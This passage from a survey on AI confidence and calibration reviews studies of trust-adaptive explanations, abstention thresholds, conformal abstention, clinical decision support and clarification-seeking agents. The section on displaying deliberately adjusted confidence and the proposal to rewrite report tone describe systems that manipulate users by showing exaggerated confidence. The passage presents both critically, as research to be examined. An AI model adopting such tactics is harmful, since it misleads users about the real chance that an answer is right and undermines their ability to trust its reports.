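The researchers therefore tried to counteract unusually low or high trust. If the last trust rating was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the main test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B answered school science questions. It produced ten lines of reasoning for each question, gave the most common answer and used that answer's share of the ten as its confidence. The explanation came from one of those ten.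 When trust was high, it came from one that had reached the other answer, if there was one.

| Measure, at moments of low or high trust | No adaptation | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, but each group had only 30 people. The comparison group saw no explanations, so this test can't separate the benefit of adapting the help from the benefit of the explanations. The earlier experiments with the simulated AI are more informative here, because some groups saw an explanation every time. Constant explanations generally helped less than adapted ones, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

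The method changes the explanation but not the displayed confidence. It also treats very high trust as a problem, though such trust may be justified. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the user is right 60% of the time, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable, and most arguments against the AI's answers will be against correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability instead.

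An assistant in real use would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of doing this from the interaction, such as using the AI's recent accuracy. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. Asking users how much they trust the AI after every answer would work better, but it would soon annoy them, and most would be rating the AI without knowing whether it had been right.

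Making people wait can also help. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance when users' trust in the AI was high. Telling users with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

### Using the person's own chance of being right

Whether to follow a model also depends on how likely the person is to be right without it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability $h$, the model is right with probability $m$, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

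$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h) + h(1-m)}$$

Suppose two people, one from group A and one from group B, are each right 70% of the time. The model's stated confidence is 80% for both, but it is right 85% of the time for A and 60% for B. When the model disagrees with them, it is right 71% of the time for the person from A, who should switch to its answer, but only 39% of the time for the person from B, who should not. Someone in group B who is right only half the time should switch, because the model would be right in 60% of their disagreements. A system with both the model's accuracy for the group and the person's own accuracy could therefore give each person better advice than the 80% figure does.

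In practice, people rely on how confident they feel. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 121 people predicted from short company reports whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants gave a prediction and their confidence in it, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final choice, making 2,420 decisions in total. For each task, the researchers told them that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate, chosen at random.

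People's own confidence mattered more than the AI's stated accuracy. When the AI's prediction differed from their own, confident people adopted it 29.8% of the time if its stated accuracy was 80%. Even when its stated accuracy was 51%, close to chance, less confident people adopted it 39.8% of the time.

| Participant's confidence | Right AI predictions adopted | Wrong AI predictions adopted |
|---|---|---|
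| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues propose "self-confidence shaping", which would lower people's confidence when they are likely to reject good advice and raise it when they are likely to accept bad advice. They report possible gains in team performance of 47.6% and 51.6%, but these figures are relative differences in how often people adopted the AI's prediction (41.2% versus 27.9%, and 20.9% versus 43.2%), not differences in accuracy. The researchers also compared these decisions without trying to change anyone's confidence. People may feel confident about easier questions, so raising their confidence on a hard one might not produce the same behaviour.

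The proposal also requires knowing whether to raise or lower a person's confidence. If the figures in the table did reflect cause and effect, raising people's confidence from low to high would lead them to adopt 22.3 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions, but also 13.3 fewer of every 100 right ones. That would improve accuracy only if the AI were right in less than about 63% of disagreements. A system would first have to estimate how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person, and it could simply show the user that estimate.

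The researchers could predict whether a person's confidence would be high or low from the person's traits and the text with about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version of a report than a neutral one, so the researchers suggest changing confidence by rewriting the report in a more positive or negative tone. But a more positive report may also lead an investor to expect a higher price. An investor who learned that the system had changed the tone to influence them would have good reason to stop trusting it.

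### Displaying deliberately adjusted confidence

A system could also adjust the confidence it states so that people make better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue that calibrated confidence may not be best for people who use it badly. They tested this on four tasks with two options each, such as identifying a city from a photograph or spotting sarcasm in a comment.

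In the first study, 246 people answered each question, saw advice and could then adjust their answer. The advice was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time. It was presented as coming from an AI but was the average of earlier participants' answers. People's accuracy on the four tasks ranged from 64% to 73% before the advice and from 74% to 77% after it, which was lower than if they had copied the advice every time.

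The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then chose the adjustment that should lead to the best final answers. For the option that the advice favours, it has the form

$$\text{logit}(c') = \alpha\,\text{logit}(c) + \beta$$

where $c$ is the original confidence and $c'$ is the displayed one. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The favoured option never changes. Unlike Platt scaling, which uses a similar formula, this method chooses the values for their effect on the user. In tests with new participants on all four tasks, exaggerated confidence led to better final answers.

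The argument for adjusting the confidence shown to users is that people misinterpret it anyway. If someone gives too little weight to a true 80%, showing 92% may bring their decision closer to the best one. Showing the accurate number does not obviously serve the user better if it leads to a worse decision.

But the user will probably take a displayed 80% to mean 80%. Suppose a traveller asks whether they need a visa, and the model is 60% sure that they don't. Displaying 80% may make the traveller more likely to accept the model's answer, which is probably right. It may also persuade them not to check with the embassy, when they would have checked if shown 60%. The adjustment improves the choice between two answers but can harm any other decision that depends on the number. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

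The gain may not last either. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not notice the exaggeration. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, an adjustment of the same size as in the example, 1 on the logit scale, made the AI overconfident. With feedback, participants learned to correct for it within 50 trials. Users who learn that a system exaggerates may also discount its confidence after it stops exaggerating. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning whether the answer was right reduced trust by an average of 0.57 points when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, compared with 0.41 when it had expressed low confidence.

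Exaggeration also helps only people who follow advice too rarely. In the first ten trials of the dot experiment, participants with the overconfident AI were right 55% of the time, versus 62% for those with the standard AI, because they accepted too many wrong answers. A system could tailor the adjustment to each person, but two people would then see different percentages for the same answer, and neither would know the answer's real chance of being right.

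A system can try to correct under-reliance without changing the probability it reports. It could show the true 80% and, if it has the data, add that this user has been right on 65% of similar questions. It could also decide the clear cases itself. Cohen and colleagues tried this in a reanalysis of their visual puzzles. They accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one and otherwise kept the person's answer, which raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The reanalysis used answers people had already given, so the method still needs a test with new participants. It also takes some decisions out of people's hands, so users should be told about it and be able to refuse.

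## Fitting uncertainty to a particular application

Someone choosing a film can act on an answer that is 60% likely to be right, but someone asking whether two medicines are safe together probably should not. A system that decides when to answer therefore needs a confidence threshold that reflects how harmful a mistake would be. It may also need to measure uncertainty differently, because a detail that matters in one use can be irrelevant in another.

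### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and abstaining is worth 0. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of giving it is

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The table applies the formula to an answer with 80% confidence.

| Cost of a wrong answer ($c$) | Threshold for answering | Expected value of an 80% answer |
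|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 |

A user with $c = 1$ should get the answer and a user with $c = 9$ should not, even though the model and its confidence are the same for both.

If abstaining is worth $a$ points rather than 0, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$. In an emergency, for example, having no answer might be worth −2 points to the user. With $c = 9$, the threshold then falls from 90% to (−2 + 9)/10, or 70%, so the system should give the 80% answer instead of abstaining.

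The rule also depends on the stated confidence being accurate for the person asking. In the earlier example, the model states 80% confidence to everyone but is right 85% of the time for group A and 60% for group B. If $c = 3$ for all users, the threshold is 75%, so the system answers both groups. Members of A gain 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 points per answer, while members of B lose 0.60 points. Adjusting the threshold to the penalty for mistakes cannot correct this, because the penalty is the same for both groups.

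### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Most benchmarks count only right answers, which amounts to setting $c$ to 0, so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This penalty is the threshold formula solved for $c$, so it is 3 points for a target of 75% and 9 for a target of 90%.

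A single model could be the best choice at every threshold if the prompt states the target; otherwise, the developer has to choose one level of caution for everybody. Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour behavioural calibration, which requires the model to abstain at the right times but not to state a probability.

In a test called RiskEval, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models, mostly from 2025, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. The models answered nearly all the questions whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

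The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold formula to each model's stated confidence. The table shows some results on HLE, a set of very difficult exam questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled so that they can be compared across penalties, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the formula decides |
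|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The formula helped every model, but all ten still scored below 0. Users with such a high penalty for wrong answers would have done better with a system that never answered. The formula fails here because the models are badly overconfident. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, so a model that states 95% confidence in most of its wrong answers will give those answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5 nano came closest to 0, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the formula almost always made it abstain.

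Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got a more encouraging result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured the models' confidence without letting them abstain, then asked the questions again with "abstain" as a fifth option. Confidence predicted when a model would abstain far better than the question's topic did, or how easily a search could find relevant information.

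To test whether confidence was the cause, they changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and added this to its activations while it answered new questions. The model then abstained less often, and it abstained more often when they subtracted the difference instead. In a final experiment, they told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a given threshold. They report that the models used their confidence to follow this instruction.

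These two results are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold and the steps for applying it, while RiskEval gave them a penalty from which they had to work out the threshold. Some of RiskEval's question sets were also much harder, and most of its questions were not multiple choice. Kumaran's team left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it had abstained only 4% of the time, so the published results cover only models that already abstained more often. A developer who knows how bad a wrong answer would be for a user, compared with no answer, should probably calculate the threshold and put that in the prompt instead of the penalty. The threshold would still be useful only if the model's confidence were accurate.

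### Training a model to follow the target

Developers can also train a model to follow any confidence target given in the prompt. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the penalties from the formula, but the resulting model abstained equally often at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO.

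GRPO has the model try each question several times, then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains on three of four attempts and gives a wrong answer on the other. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and the wrong answer's adjusted reward is −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. With a penalty of 9, it is −6.75/3.897, which is also −1.73. The division removes the difference between the penalties, so the model cannot learn to be more careful when the penalty is larger. The penalty's size matters only if the attempts at a question include a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, which was rare.

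The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The adjusted rewards in the example are then −0.75 and −6.75. This creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100% and a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target $t$ by

$$(1-t)^b$$

and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. At a target of 90%, a right answer starts out worth 1 and a wrong one −9, and by the end they are worth 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio stays the same, so the model should still answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

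With RLEC, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, abstained, from about 19% to 49% over eight sets of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 percentage points short of the highest target. A user with $c = 9$ who relied on these answers would score an average of 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.90 points per answer.

How well the model meets the target depends heavily on the subject. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model met every target on school mathematics. On the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, it fell short by an average of 37 points over targets from 0% to 90%. It could correctly answer only 8% of those questions, and it abstained far too rarely on the rest. Someone who sets a 90% target to avoid mistakes about obscure facts would get little protection.

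A simpler alternative is to train the model to state its confidence, as in the RLCR method described earlier, and have a program withhold answers whose confidence is below the target. He and colleagues scored both approaches with a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target. RLEC did better with the larger model (0.261 against 0.236) and worse with the smaller one (0.214 against 0.235). RLEC also allows finer control, because the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points. But a stated confidence lets users see how close an answer came to their threshold and change their minds, while RLEC gives them only an answer or a refusal.

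### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention leaves the model unchanged and sets the threshold using past questions. In the version by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, the developer chooses how often the system should answer. The method then finds a suitable cut-off and estimates how many of the answers will be right:

1. The model answers $n$ past questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score, such as its perplexity.
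2. The developer sorts the scores and sets the cut-off by the same rule as in split conformal prediction. To answer at least half of new questions using 999 past ones, the cut-off is the 500th-lowest score.
3. The system answers a new question only if its score is no higher than the cut-off.
4. The developer counts how many of the right past answers are below the cut-off and calculates a lower limit on accuracy.

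If $m$ of the $n$ past answers are right, and $k$ of those are at or below the cut-off, the limit for a system that answers at least a share $s$ of questions is

$$\frac{k/(m+1)}{s + 1/(n+1)} \times \frac{m}{n}$$

Suppose 600 of the 999 answers are right, and 420 of those are among the 500 answers with the lowest uncertainty. The limit is (420/601)/0.501 × 600/999, or about 84%, which is nearly the same as the share of right answers among those 500.

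The guarantee on how often the system answers holds if new questions resemble the past ones, but the limit on accuracy is only approximate. The proof of that limit treats $m/n$, the accuracy on the past questions, as the true accuracy. With 999 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the true accuracy could easily be 3 points higher or lower. Both the guarantee and the limit apply only on average over all users.

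Even if 84% of the answers are right overall, some may not be worth giving. For a user with $c = 3$, the answers are worth 0.84 − 3 × 0.16 = 0.36 points on average. But those just below the cut-off might be right only 60% of the time, and the user would lose an average of 0.60 points on each of them, so the system would serve this user better by answering less often.

Xu and colleagues also improve the uncertainty score by measuring how much the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. Across six datasets, the answers their system gave were right 75.0% of the time on average. That accuracy only breaks even for $c = 3$ and is far too low for $c = 9$.

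### Measuring uncertainty by what the user needs

So far, an answer has been either right or wrong. In many uses, an answer can be partly right or good enough, and people disagree about which details matter. Wang and Holmes (2025), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by starting from a score for how well one answer would serve if another were the truth. Uncertainty is then the loss the user should expect from the best available answer:

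$$R(x) = \min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\,r(y', y)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y'$ is an answer the system could give, and $y$ is an answer drawn from the model's own distribution, which stands in for the truth. The loss $r(y', y)$ is low if $y'$ would be a good answer when $y$ is true. In practice, the system samples several answers, calculates each one's average loss against all the samples, and picks the answer with the lowest average.

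Suppose someone asks when a museum opened. Of ten sampled answers, three are 2 May 1898, four are 3 May 1898 and three are 5 May 1898.

| Use | Loss | Best answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay that mentions the year | 0 if the year is right, 1 if not | 1898 | 0 |
| A plaque with the exact date | 0 if the date is right, 1 if not | 3 May 1898 | 0.6 |
| An anniversary event in the same week | Number of days between the dates | 3 May 1898 | 0.9 days |

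The model's outputs are the same in each row. Semantic entropy treats the dates as three different meanings, so it would give 1.09 nats for all three uses, which would worry the essay writer needlessly.

Wang and Holmes give another example in which comparing meanings fails. A model may give the same answer each time but cite different facts from the many that support it. Few of its responses imply one another, so semantic entropy is very high, which wrongly suggests that the model is uncertain of the answer. A loss that depends only on the answer would be 0. A student who needs a full list of reasons would use a different loss, because the variation is a problem for them.

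The cost-based threshold is a special case of this formula. If the system can either answer or abstain, and the loss is −1 for a right answer, $c$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then answering has the lower expected loss only when $p > c/(1+c)$. In the museum example, the model gives its best answer a 40% chance of being right, so it should put a date on the plaque only if $c$ is below 0.67.

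Calibration also has a natural meaning here. Among answers with an expected loss of 0.2, the average loss should turn out to be 0.2, and the calibration error is the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl|\,f(s) - s\,\bigr|$$

where $f(s)$ is the average loss that users actually suffer when the expected loss is $s$. This works for translations and summaries that nobody could simply mark right or wrong. Developers can also require the match to hold within groups, including demographic ones.

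The experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now outdated. On five sets of questions, the expected loss estimated from ten samples was generally better calibrated than stated confidence or P(True), except on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because only the new measure used the scoring rule that also judged the answers.

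A second experiment tested whether the method can identify when more information would help. The models translated English sentences into Tamil and Kurdish after seeing four example translations, and could see 128 examples for some of the sentences. The researchers estimated how much the extra examples would reduce the expected loss for each sentence. Choosing sentences for the larger set by this estimate gave better translations than choosing at random, but choosing by total uncertainty did not always beat random choice. Much of the total uncertainty came from the many acceptable ways to word a translation, which extra examples cannot change.

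The losses in these experiments came from a general rating of consistency and a standard translation score, not from individual users. The same formula would work with a personal loss, but somebody has to supply it. Asking people for a value of $c$ is unlikely to work. It is easier to ask whether they would want an answer with a one in five chance of being wrong, and someone who is undecided has a threshold of about 80%. Like semantic entropy, the method misses mistakes that every sample repeats.

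### Clinical decisions

Clinicians may react to a confidence score in ways that a formula for the best decision does not capture. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was an image classifier with 81% accuracy, not a language model. The clinicians saw ten images without help, ten with the AI's diagnosis and ten with its probability for each diagnosis. The last two sets of ten also showed where a tumour might be.

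The researchers counted a top probability of at least 90% as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence. They compared both with the images where participants saw a diagnosis but no probability.

| Measure | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated up to 5 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI, rated up to 5 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
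| Share of diagnoses that were right | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Time taken | Longer (p = 0.009) | No clear change (p = 0.818) |

Low confidence made the clinicians more cautious, slightly reducing their trust and agreement. The paper's summary also claims that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase in the table could easily be due to chance.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence caused over-reliance, because accuracy fell by 1.5 points. This is weak evidence because the drop is small and the accuracy table seems to contain an error. It reports the 8.7-point fall for low confidence as compatible with chance but the 1.5-point fall as not, which would require the low-confidence estimate to be about 30 times less precise. Participants also always saw the plain diagnoses before the probabilities, so practice or fatigue could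 explain some of the differences. Images that make an AI unsure may also be harder for people.

A single 90% cut-off is also a poor guide to what a clinician should do. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. An image that is 93% likely to be benign and 7% likely to be malignant would count as high confidence in this experiment, but the patient should have the biopsy. The probabilities for all three diagnoses are therefore more useful than a label, provided they are calibrated.

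The clinicians in this experiment worked online, away from the pressures of treating patients, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test how the system would fit into normal clinical work. The medical question-answering test by Cherian and colleagues is even further from practice because it involved no clinical decisions. A hospital study would need to report what happened to patients after clinicians accepted or rejected the advice.

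### Predictions about individuals

Some questions about a person have no certain answer, however much information the model has. Folktexts (Cruz et al., 2024) is a benchmark that tests language models on such questions. As Devic and colleagues describe it, the model receives facts about an individual from US Census data and answers a question about that person. Each task has hundreds of thousands of cases, and people with the same recorded features often have different outcomes.

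If 300 of 1,000 people with identical records earn more than a certain amount, the best possible confidence that any one of them does is 30%. A model that predicts "no" with complete confidence would be right 70% of the time and have a calibration error of 30 points. Because many people share the same record, researchers can check the model's probability for that exact record.

In the 2024 tests, some methods for getting confidence from language models did not work well on such questions. A method that does well on trivia may therefore be a poor choice for estimating someone's income or health. The models tested are now out of date, but there is still reason to test separately, because a better model can become more confident and more accurate on trivia, while here it should settle on 30%.

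Abstaining is less useful for these predictions. With $c = 3$, a system would never answer the income question, because even the better guess has only a 70% chance of being right. Devic and colleagues point out that a doctor in an emergency department or a bank considering a mortgage has to decide anyway, often with incomplete records. They need the probability itself so that they can weigh it against the consequences of their own decisions.

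The person harmed by a wrong decision may not be the user. Suppose a bank gains 1 unit when a borrower repays a loan and loses 9 when they don't. It should lend only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, so it would turn down applicants with an 85% chance, even though most of them would have repaid. An applicant would set the threshold much lower. Calibrated probabilities make this disagreement visible, but they cannot determine whose losses should count.

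### Agents that ask for clarification

An AI agent that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and buying a product, can be unsure whether an action will work or what the user wants. Only the user can resolve the second doubt. Wang and Holmes note that their measure of reducible uncertainty also applies to clarifying questions. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a customer wants a black shirt and a 40% chance that they want a blue one, and buying the wrong colour means a loss of 1 point. Guessing black has an expected loss of 0.4, and asking removes it. If the time and annoyance of answering a question count as a loss of 0.1 points, the agent should ask. It should not ask a regular customer whose history makes black 95% likely, because the expected loss is then only 0.05. It also should not ask someone who doesn't mind which colour they get.

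*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs only a prompt. At each step, the agent states its confidence in its next action and separately rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not mention, and 1 means essential details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

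The test used a simulated online shop and household. Matsnev had removed details from about half of the tasks, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 100 tasks in each setting. The comparison methods also let the agent ask questions, but had it state only one confidence score, which it either discarded or kept for later steps. The table gives averages over the five models. F1 here measures how well the agent's questions picked out the incomplete requests. The last row is calculated for an agent that asks every time.

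| Method | Shop: F1 | Shop: right decisions | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, forgotten | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, remembered | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked clearly better than using a single score. But in the shop setting, GLM-4.7 was the only agent that did better than chance at deciding whether to ask, with 72% of its decisions right. In the household setting, the method was better than always asking because it avoided many unnecessary questions.

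Asking more often did not lead to more completed tasks, even though the simulated user supplied all the missing details. On the household tasks, agents with the separate score completed 37% on average, compared with 41% for both other methods. Most of the difference came from DeepSeek, whose success rate fell from 54% with a single forgotten score to 23% with the separate score. Across all five benchmarks, the average success rate was 27.0% with the separate score and 28.6% with the simplest method. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents directing their reasoning at the request instead of the task, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

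The agents' confidence in their actions often distinguished successes from failures well but greatly overstated how often they would succeed. In the standard version of the shop, GPT-5.1 with the simplest method had an AUROC of 0.86. It completed 32% of its tasks, but its final confidence averaged about 80%. A user with $c = 1$ would let an agent proceed at 80% confidence, expecting to gain 0.6 points per task, but would lose an average of 0.36. On a third benchmark, which imitates real websites, the same method had an AUROC of 0.42, so its confidence did not help identify failures. Across all the methods and benchmarks, GPT-5.1's calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.66.

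Some confidence scores may also rank tasks well for reasons that have little to do with confidence. Scoring each household task by the geometric mean of the agent's confidence at each step gave an AUROC of at least 0.90. But ranking the tasks only by how few steps they took gave 0.96 to 0.99, because agents that fail tend to keep trying for longer.

A developer could correct the overconfidence by rescaling the confidence scores on tasks with known outcomes, and could set the threshold for asking according to how serious a mistake would be. Matsnev tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that no single value was best for all models and settings. Those tests did not penalise the agent for asking. Users may stop using an agent that asks about every purchase, but if the agent buys the wrong flight, they may lose far more than the few seconds it takes to answer a question. The threshold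 therefore has to suit the particular users and purchases.
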